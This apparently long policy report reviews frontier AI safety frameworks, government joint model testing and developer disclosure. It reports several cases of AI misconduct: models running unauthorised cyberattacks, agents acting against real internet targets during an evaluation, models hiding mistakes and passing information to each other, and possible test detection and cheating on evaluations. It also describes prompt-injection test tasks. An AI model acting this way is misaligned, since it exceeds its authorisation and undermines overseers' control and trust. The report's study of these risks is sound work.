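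The promise to publish covered these companies even if some could argue that they had fallen behind and had no frontier AI to assess. The signatories defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, but the promise had a deadline and made no exception for companies without such a model. Smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver kept it. Releasing models openly does not excuse a company either, since Meta published a framework while it was giving away its Llama models. Mistral has answered its critics with a related argument. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that the company told the news agency AFP that the Future of Life Institute's assessment method does not suit its approach to developing models.

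### What the frameworks contain

A company can meet the deadline by publishing a framework that leaves out much of what the eight clauses require. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found a week after the Paris summit that most of the original sixteen companies had not delivered every component of the promise. It named Mistral, Meta and xAI among them, although Meta and xAI had published something.

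Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scored zero on a criterion if its framework did not mention it and 100% if it met the highest standard. Writing "we will" earned more than "we may". Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

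These scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. To see what AI companies could do now, Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company had achieved on each criterion and combined them using the same weights. A company that copied all its competitors' best provisions would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting provisions that their competitors already have.

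The thresholds required by clause II are mostly vague. Many companies refer to a model that gives an attacker "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help is meaningful. A few companies are more precise. xAI set its limit for misuse at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is the equivalent of a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But no company states what probability it would accept for a harm of a given size, so readers of the frameworks cannot tell whether a company would tolerate a one-in-ten chance of a hundred deaths or only a one-in-a-million chance.

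Clause III covers safeguards. Amazon gives nearly three pages of detail on its security, while xAI says only that it has implemented appropriate standards. No company sets a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. The median score for safeguards against loss of control was only 6%.

No company scored above 50% for its commitment to stop development, the main promise in clause IV. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta might be free to continue if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous model.

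Companies did better at describing who decides on a release, as clause VI requires, but few have a senior executive responsible for risk or an internal audit of it. G42 promises yearly external audits. Anthropic planned roughly yearly third-party reviews, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. All twelve companies scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

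These grades are for documents, and companies may behave better or worse than they write. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders review whether companies follow their frameworks. A reviewer could interpret a vague commitment in many ways, so the company could translate it into specific controls beforehand, as companies already do for financial audits. This would make clause VI much easier to check, though a company might choose controls it knows it can meet.

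The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies more broadly. In July 2026 it published grades that seven experts gave to nine companies, using 37 indicators that include model performance, whistleblowing policy, and incident response. Seven of the nine companies are Seoul signatories.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: framework | Future of Life Institute: framework | Future of Life Institute: overall |
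|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No framework | D- | D- |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, and neither gave any company close to full marks. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, which score nearly the same in the first column but far apart in the last. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their own focus on written promises. Meta is more explicit about how disasters might happen and how it will monitor released models, while Google often uses phrases like "if deemed necessary", but Google gains in the other rankings from its safety research and model cards. Zhipu received a D- despite having no framework,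 which the Institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation rather than to anything the company leads on. On the Seoul promises, the first column is the closest measure of what companies wrote, and the others are better evidence of how seriously they take safety in general.

The grades also came at different times. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, while the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 2026, after Anthropic had replaced that policy. The Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from the previous July, gave Anthropic 2.64 points on a scale where an A is worth 4. A year later Anthropic had 2.66, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each gained a little. Yet the Institute found in the later report that all four had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. A company can evidently drop a central promise and keep its overall grade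 by doing better elsewhere.

Some companies weakened their frameworks within months. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to external testing of its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. It also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft after releasing Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded them. Google DeepMind removed a benchmark for AI that doubles the speed of AI research and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. If the two companies gave none, they broke the promise in the Seoul preamble to explain changes publicly, which is one of the few Seoul promises that anyone can check.

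Legislation may make this worse. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own safety framework, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the late model card

On 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris deadline, Google released its most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the public as "experimental". It did not publish a model card until 16 April, and that first version was short. In August, according to TIME magazine, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including some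 by outside testers.

Google may well have assessed the model before releasing it, as clause I requires. The parliamentarians' complaint is stronger under clause VII, on transparency, and under the preamble, where companies promised to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly. But neither sets a deadline, so Google could publish three weeks late by any ordinary standard and still claim to have complied. Google's own framework does not commit it to publishing any evaluation results, according to Stelling and colleagues.

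The label "experimental" should not make much difference, because people could use and misuse the model from the first day. The parliamentarians were right about the purpose of the commitments, even if Google had an arguable defence under the wording. The fixed timetable they asked for would have brought the wording into line with the purpose.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic was among the first companies to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the May 2025 version, it committed to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to pausing on its own. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

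The change was less sudden than it looked, because Anthropic had already written in the older policy that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor built something equally dangerous without equivalent protection. Still, the new policy turned this possible exception into a general condition.

Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with clause IV. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model "at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors might do. Anthropic can defend itself by citing the preamble, where the signatories described their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)", which include clause IV, as open to change. The preamble also requires companies to give public reasons for such changes, which Anthropic did extensively and xAI and Google had failed to do. On this reading, a company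 can abandon the strictest promise made at Seoul without breaking the agreement, provided it explains why. That may be a correct reading of a badly drafted text, but few people can have understood the promise that way when ministers announced it.

The argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the dangerous models still get built, and the careful developer has less influence over them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has similarly pointed out that fixed thresholds put a company at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. But when each company measures itself by its competitors, one company's lower standard gives all the others a reason to lower theirs.

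The Seoul commitments offered a way out of this problem, because sixteen competitors made the same promise at the same time. That promise would have reassured Anthropic only if Anthropic could believe the others would keep it. By February 2026, eight signatories had no framework, some of the rest had weakened theirs, and strong developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had never signed. Anthropic's doubts about its competitors were reasonable, but its decision also gave them more reason to doubt Anthropic.

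Other companies have moved the same way. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described a "moving goalpost", and the Institute advised Anthropic to reverse the change. The report suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but no company offered to go first. The two would do so only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

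### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, High and Critical. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and that it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI described Astra as its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

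Clause IV allows a company to release a model that crosses a threshold if safeguards bring the remaining risk back below it, for example by restricting who can use the dangerous abilities. OpenAI went further in the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, promising to "halt further development" at the Critical level. However, it specified its security measures in detail only for models at the High level. When Astra reached Critical, outsiders therefore had no published standard for judging whether OpenAI's protections were good enough.

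They did get some independent evidence at the end of September. The British AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. This confirms that Astra needs strong safeguards, but clause IV depends on how well the filters work when they are on, which the test did not measure.

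OpenAI was more open about Astra than Google had been about Gemini, because it announced the problem weeks before the release. It also seems to have slowed down. But OpenAI itself made the final judgment about the remaining risk. Its framework lets its leaders decide without the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. In July, the Future of Life Institute had urged OpenAI to remove that power. The available facts don't show whether OpenAI kept clause IV or released a model that was too dangerous by its own standard.

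Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned public release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The public learned of the decision from the press. Shelving the release may be the closest any company has come to the kind of restraint that clause IV describes.

### Did Seoul cause the frameworks?

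Three of the most important frameworks are older than the Seoul commitments, so for their developers the commitments turned an existing practice into a public promise. Companies began to publish such documents in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. When OpenAI signed at Seoul, its head of global affairs pointed to the framework it had adopted the year before, and Google DeepMind also had one by then. The British government therefore asked companies to publish only "where they have not done so already".

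The case for Seoul's influence is much stronger for the companies that published their safety frameworks later. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found that only four companies had a framework in September 2024, four months after the summit. By March 2025 there were twelve, and several of the new ones had come out in the week of the Paris summit, when the Seoul promise fell due. The deadline very probably explains when these companies published, because so many are unlikely to have chosen that week independently. It may also explain why some of them published at all, though some might have done so anyway to keep up with competitors or prepare for European law.

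The prospect of the Bletchley summit in November 2023 may also have encouraged even the first frameworks, since companies issued statements about their safety policies before the meeting. It cannot explain all of them, because Anthropic and METR had been working on the idea for their own reasons.

In 2023, before Seoul, AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these set no deadline for producing a specific document. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded what the companies had disclosed about keeping them. The top six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each scored at least 60%. However, much of the commitments' wording was too vague to establish what a company had to do, and nobody had set up a way to monitor the results. The study recommends that, six months after making a promise,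 companies report what they have done and whether they would have done it anyway.

The Seoul signatories did better in one respect by naming a document and a date, and this part of the agreement produced the clearest results. But they repeated the other mistake, since governments gave nobody the job of checking compliance. METR, the Midas Project and others have done the checking instead, without any power to demand answers. Companies that missed the deadline have faced few consequences. Mistral still had no published framework in July 2026, yet in November it signed the Paris Declaration, making a new promise to disclose the risks of its models.

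### The New Delhi commitments

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made two more voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They said that they would share anonymised, aggregated evidence of how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills, and that they would improve how they evaluate models in different languages and cultural settings.

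Both promises suit the broader agenda of the New Delhi summit, but they add very little on severe risk. Multilingual evaluation could help if companies also test whether their safeguards hold in less common languages, which attackers can use too. Usage data could reveal patterns of misuse, though aggregated figures about jobs and skills are unlikely to. Neither promise requires a company to set a threshold, hold back a dangerous model or let outsiders check its safety tests. They also don't set a new date for the eight companies that missed the Seoul deadline to publish their frameworks.

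## What have governments learned by testing models together?

Governments have so far learned more from joint testing about how to test AI models than about the models themselves. In three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, members of the Network found that minor choices by testers can change a model's score by several points, and that automated grading often differs from human judgment. Much of what governments have published about dangerous abilities in new models comes from one member, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers.

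### From Bletchley to the Network

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, a group of governments and leading AI companies agreed that states should have a part in testing new models before and after release. The UK's AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, according to *Updates on AISI's work*, a dated list of its publications. By May 2024 it also had partnerships with public bodies in France, the United States and Canada.

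Governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 that their institutes would cooperate. This cooperation became the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they launched in San Francisco in November 2024. The Network's *Mission statement* (2024) lists ten members: the European Commission and government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership has not changed since, and does not include China or India.

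In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members removed "safety" from the Network's name and Britain became its coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United States gives a more political reason for taking part. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, writes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it wants technical practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

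National institutes also changed their names. Britain's replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

All three of the Network's joint exercises were about methods of measurement and took place before it changed its name, so the new name changed its work less than one might expect. The technical focus may also have helped keep the United States in the Network. The US government rejects global governance of AI but still hosted the San Diego meeting.

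### The three joint exercises

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models in each half of the exercise |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information; two public sets of hacking challenges |
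| Languages | 14, for general knowledge only | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks only |
| Who ran the tests | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Singapore for fraud and leaks; United Kingdom, EU and Australia for hacking |
| What other members did | Discussed the results | Translated prompts and rated answers | Translated tasks and tools, rated answers, read transcripts, ran variations |

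The first exercise was a trial run with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Experts from the three institutes met weekly to compare their methods. Two of their tests had become too easy to separate good models, but they used them anyway because the aim was to practise working together (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Only the American institute ran the questions in fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and far worse in languages with little training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili.

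Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented their second exercise on 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the writing of the network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues published the full account a year later in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The institutes tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in other languages, such as Telugu or Farsi. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards). Native speakers then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning relevant and not helpful to someone who intends harm.

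On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The published results do not show which was Mistral Large and which was Gemma 2. Safeguards in other languages were generally a little weaker than in English, by at most 10 to 15%. Jailbreaking was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, though, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

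In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents, which are AI systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this half in detail. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send out private data or money. Other tasks were harmless but risky if done carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could do real damage.

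The better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% by language, and the other passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These rates are much lower than those in the second exercise, and Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots. But the testers also failed an agent for refusing a harmless task and, in some cases, for being unable to work its tools. In English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. The better agent's 54% failure rate therefore includes failures in which it did nothing dangerous.

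UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarises the half of the exercise on hacking, which Britain led. Teams from Britain, the EU and Australia ran two openly available models on two public sets of challenges, and five members analysed the transcripts. They mainly wanted to see which test settings affected the results. Changing a single tool or instruction made little difference. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate and hardly affected the other's. A government that uses the same temperature for every model could therefore understate what some of them can do.

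All three exercises were small. In the second and most of the third, the institutes based their figures on a single run per model and language. With 156 tasks per language, a gap of two percentage points between agents amounts to about three tasks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) states that the main purpose was to improve testing methods rather than to rank models. The exercises did well on that aim, but they gave ministers very little help in deciding whether any particular model was safe to release.

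The Network does not appear to have run a fourth joint exercise. UK AISI's publications list, which goes up to late October 2026, includes none after July 2025, although Britain coordinated the Network throughout 2026. In those months members wrote guidance instead, while agents became much more capable than the ones they had tested.

### How one model gets two scores

The maths test in the first exercise is the clearest example. Singapore's institute found that Llama solved 89.9% of the problems, Britain's found 94.8% and America's 96.4%. All three had used the same model and public problem set, shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

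To find the cause, the institutes exchanged their code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software extracted the final number in different ways. If a model runs out of space before it gives its result, or gives it in a form the software does not recognise, the tester records a mistake even if the model's reasoning was right. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%. The British figure remained 1.6 points below the American one, a gap slightly larger than the stated margins of error would explain.

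The teams got different scores on the reading test, although none of them had made a mistake. The British and Singaporean teams gave Llama basic instructions and got 73.3 and 77.5 out of 100. The American team asked it to reason step by step, spent more time improving the instructions, and got 82.7. The lower scores suggest what an ordinary user would get, while the higher one is closer to what the model can do for someone who works on the instructions. The higher score matters more for dangerous abilities, since a serious attacker would do that work too.

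Testers must also decide how many attempts to allow. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing a simulated attack each time it tries. One institute might report the average success rate, 30%. Another might allow three attempts and count any success, which would give an expected rate of about 66% (1 − 0.7³) if the attempts are independent. Neither figure is misleading if the institute explains its method, but a minister who saw only the percentages would think the institutes disagreed.

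The amount of computing an agent may use on each attempt has a similar effect, and a limit that is high enough for one generation of models can lead testers to badly underestimate the next. In the third exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) produced almost no extra successes. Less than a year later, UK AISI gave newer models up to 100 million tokens on a simulated attack, and the best of them was still improving when it reached the limit.

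Faulty test environments can also lower scores. In the third exercise, agents ran into software bugs on 13% to 40% of the hacking tasks they failed. Cheating can raise scores. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Translation brings in differences of law and culture as well as language. Canada's institute rated the Cantonese answers in the second exercise with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright of *The Waste Land*, but T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. An answer that breaks the law in one member country can therefore be harmless in another, and careful translation will not make the two scores comparable.

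Human raters graded the answers, but this is slow, so the institutes also had a separate AI model judge each one. In the second exercise, one user had a lock of hair from a named man at a named address and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what such a test needs and recommended consulting a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human rater rejected it because the tone and detail still seemed to encourage testing the hair.

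The judge and the human raters disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. If the errors all went in one direction, an institute that relied on the judge could misstate a model's score in Japanese by almost 19 points, more than the average gap between the two models. The judges did worse with agents, where one disagreed with humans on about 23% of tasks on average and the other on about 28%, usually because they were too lenient. The human ratings had weaknesses too, since some raters changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had only a few raters.

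### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of consensus, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

- decide what they want to measure before they start;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose settings that fit the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use;
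- check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and test under realistic conditions;
- take different languages and cultures into account.

Several of these points match lessons from the exercises, and no government seems likely to object to any of them. None of the points deals with the thresholds for severe risk that governments had promised in Seoul.

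The members did not agree on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm, what to test first when money and staff are short, how flexible a reporting template should be, or how to test whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. They also could not settle how much evaluators should disclose, because details that let others repeat a test may also help people reproduce a dangerous ability.

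Some members have since offered their own answers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Singapore's institute wrote about testing systems, and that France's advised evaluators with few resources to ask which results would change a decision and to begin with quick tests. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), the Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as test questions about weapons.

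The Canadian answer still leaves scores difficult to compare. Developers can train a model on any public test, so the most trustworthy tests are secret. For this reason, the American institute and the company Scale AI kept the 600 questions of their new chemistry test private. But a foreign institute cannot repeat a test it is not allowed to see. The best solution is probably for a few institutes to share secret tests with each other, though this requires more trust than publishing a list of principles.

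At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for outside evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. Under the guidance, evaluators should always grade different models by the same criteria so that results are comparable, but they may adapt the instructions for producing answers to each model if they want to know the most it can do. They should also check an automated judge against human ratings on a representative sample.

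A tester who followed this sensible advice would have avoided the trouble with the maths scores. But the members left out the areas that matter most for severe risks: tests of agents and safeguards, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, studies of how much a model helps a human attacker, and the interpretation of results. The document came out in the same month as the agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The members have said they will turn to agents next, and the framework and shared repository promised in the Paris Declaration will depend on that work.

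### Britain and the United States

Two governments can test a model together more easily than ten can. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to run joint tests and to share research, staff and access to models. They published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. These remain the best-known cases of two governments examining the same unreleased model. The reports came out about four weeks after the Claude model's release and two weeks after o1's.

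The cooperation continued, at least partly, after the change of American government. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. They did not need Moonshot's permission to test the model because it is open-weight. UK AISI's list of publications includes no joint British and American pre-deployment test after the one of o1, though the institutes may have worked together without announcing it.

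In mid-2026, Britain also signed an agreement with Australia's institute to share research findings and issued a joint statement with Germany on AI security. Such arrangements may matter more than membership of the Network to countries that cannot test frontier models themselves, if Britain shares unpublished results with them.

### What the UK institute found in 2026

The British findings are much more alarming than those of the joint exercises, partly because the models are newer. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted who could use it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute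 estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos completed 22 of them on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The institute warned that its test network had no active defenders and that Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. It therefore could not be sure that the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts, the rise to six could be partly luck, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Finishing a new simulation is stronger evidence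 of progress. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute had already cut its estimate of how long cyber abilities take to double from eight months to 4.7, and that the latest models were improving faster than that.

Scores can also shift within a single institute. The institute scored Mythos Preview at 73% on expert tasks in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in a later comparison Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. GPT-5.5 was ahead in that comparison, but it would appear to be behind if its score were set against Mythos Preview's April score.

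The tests of GPT-6 Astra examined its behaviour as much as its ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed attacks outside its assignment, which the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still made such attacks occasionally after the institute rewrote the instructions to state the limits more clearly. It often asked for permission first. When an automated reply told it to use its best judgment, it sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning identified the reply as probably automated.

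The main weakness of these results is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The Network had the same problem in 2025, when one agent helped create a false identity while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would in reality, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside the specific settings of a test.

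UK AISI published results for a harder simulation at the start of December. It had spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a setup error had given the models more access than the researchers intended, which made the test easier than planned. The gap between the generations is still striking. But researchers can no longer use the test to tell which of the two newer models is more dangerous, because both solved it in every run they completed.

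Government testing has become risky. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI found that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and has since made its test systems more secure. Newer institutes should be cautious about running similar evaluations, since one of the best-equipped government testers lost control of one. The incident is also a good argument for letting a few well-equipped institutes test on behalf of the rest.

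### Who gives access and who decides on release

The British and US governments need the developer's consent to test a closed model before release. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and it also has agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that the institute received early access to Mythos Preview. Joining the Network does not give a government this kind of access, and the ten members have not announced a joint test of any model before its release.

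The institute that runs a test sees the full results, and the developer normally learns of them too. Everyone else sees only what the institute publishes, usually after the model's release. The British findings about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, for example, appeared more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model, too late for another government to ask for changes before the release.

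No developer appears to have publicly attributed a delay to a government's test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but after its own tests. A company may quietly fix a fault that an institute has found, and Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described such a cycle of tests and repairs to NPR. But the developer still decides when the repairs are good enough. NPR found that outside evaluators have less power than the companies they assess, and this also applies to a government institute as long as the company can refuse it access. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators a larger role, including some who would work inside the companies, but did not give them the power to stop a release.

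## What do developers disclose across borders, and is it usable?

Developers publish enough for a reader abroad to learn which dangers they test for, but rarely enough to tell which of two models is more dangerous. A few governments and institutes receive much more information but can share only part of it.

### Where the information about one model goes

The table follows a model like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the developer outward.

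| Recipient | What it receives | Can the developer refuse? | What reaches other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A system card, the safety framework, and anything else OpenAI publishes | Mostly, unless a law requires publication | All of it |
| US federal agencies | Access to the model for up to 30 days before release | Yes | Only what the US government shares |
| The EU's AI Office | The full safety framework and a report on the model | No, if it offers the model in the EU | At most a summary |
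| UK AISI | The model itself, in Astra's case with the cyber filters off | Yes | Published findings, which for Astra came more than three weeks after the release began |

A system card is a longer kind of model card that also covers a product's safeguards. The developer writes it, chooses most of the tests in it and decides what to omit. Even outside testers may have little say in what the public reads. Under terms described by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Google DeepMind's outside testers choose their own methods, but Google's experts rate how serious the results are and write the reports.

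In September 2026 OpenAI also began to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) describes the first six cases, which include models that hid mistakes from users and models that used websites to pass information to each other. A foreign institute can learn from these cases what to look for in its own tests, but not how common the behaviour is, because OpenAI described individual instances and warned against treating them as a measure of frequency. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish. It knew that its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site in the spring, but the public learned of it from Reuters.

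Competing developers in the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute looked into the agreement in late 2025 but could not establish how the companies were using it.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor its Hiroshima code of conduct, a list of 11 voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI. The resulting reporting framework, launched in February 2025, is a public questionnaire on seven themes: identifying risks, managing them, transparency, internal governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Companies must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, but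 the OECD does not verify the substance.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025. Nine came from Japan, seven from the United States, and the rest from Canada, Germany, Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part. To file, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, so Chinese developers are not eligible.

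The first version had 39 questions, most of them open-ended, and no length limit, and the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Amazon's report was 23 pages and that of the Japanese start-up ABEJA was 10, according to Bogen and colleagues' list. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and only one concentrated on models. A reader comparing two reports may therefore be comparing one organisation's general practices with details of another's models.

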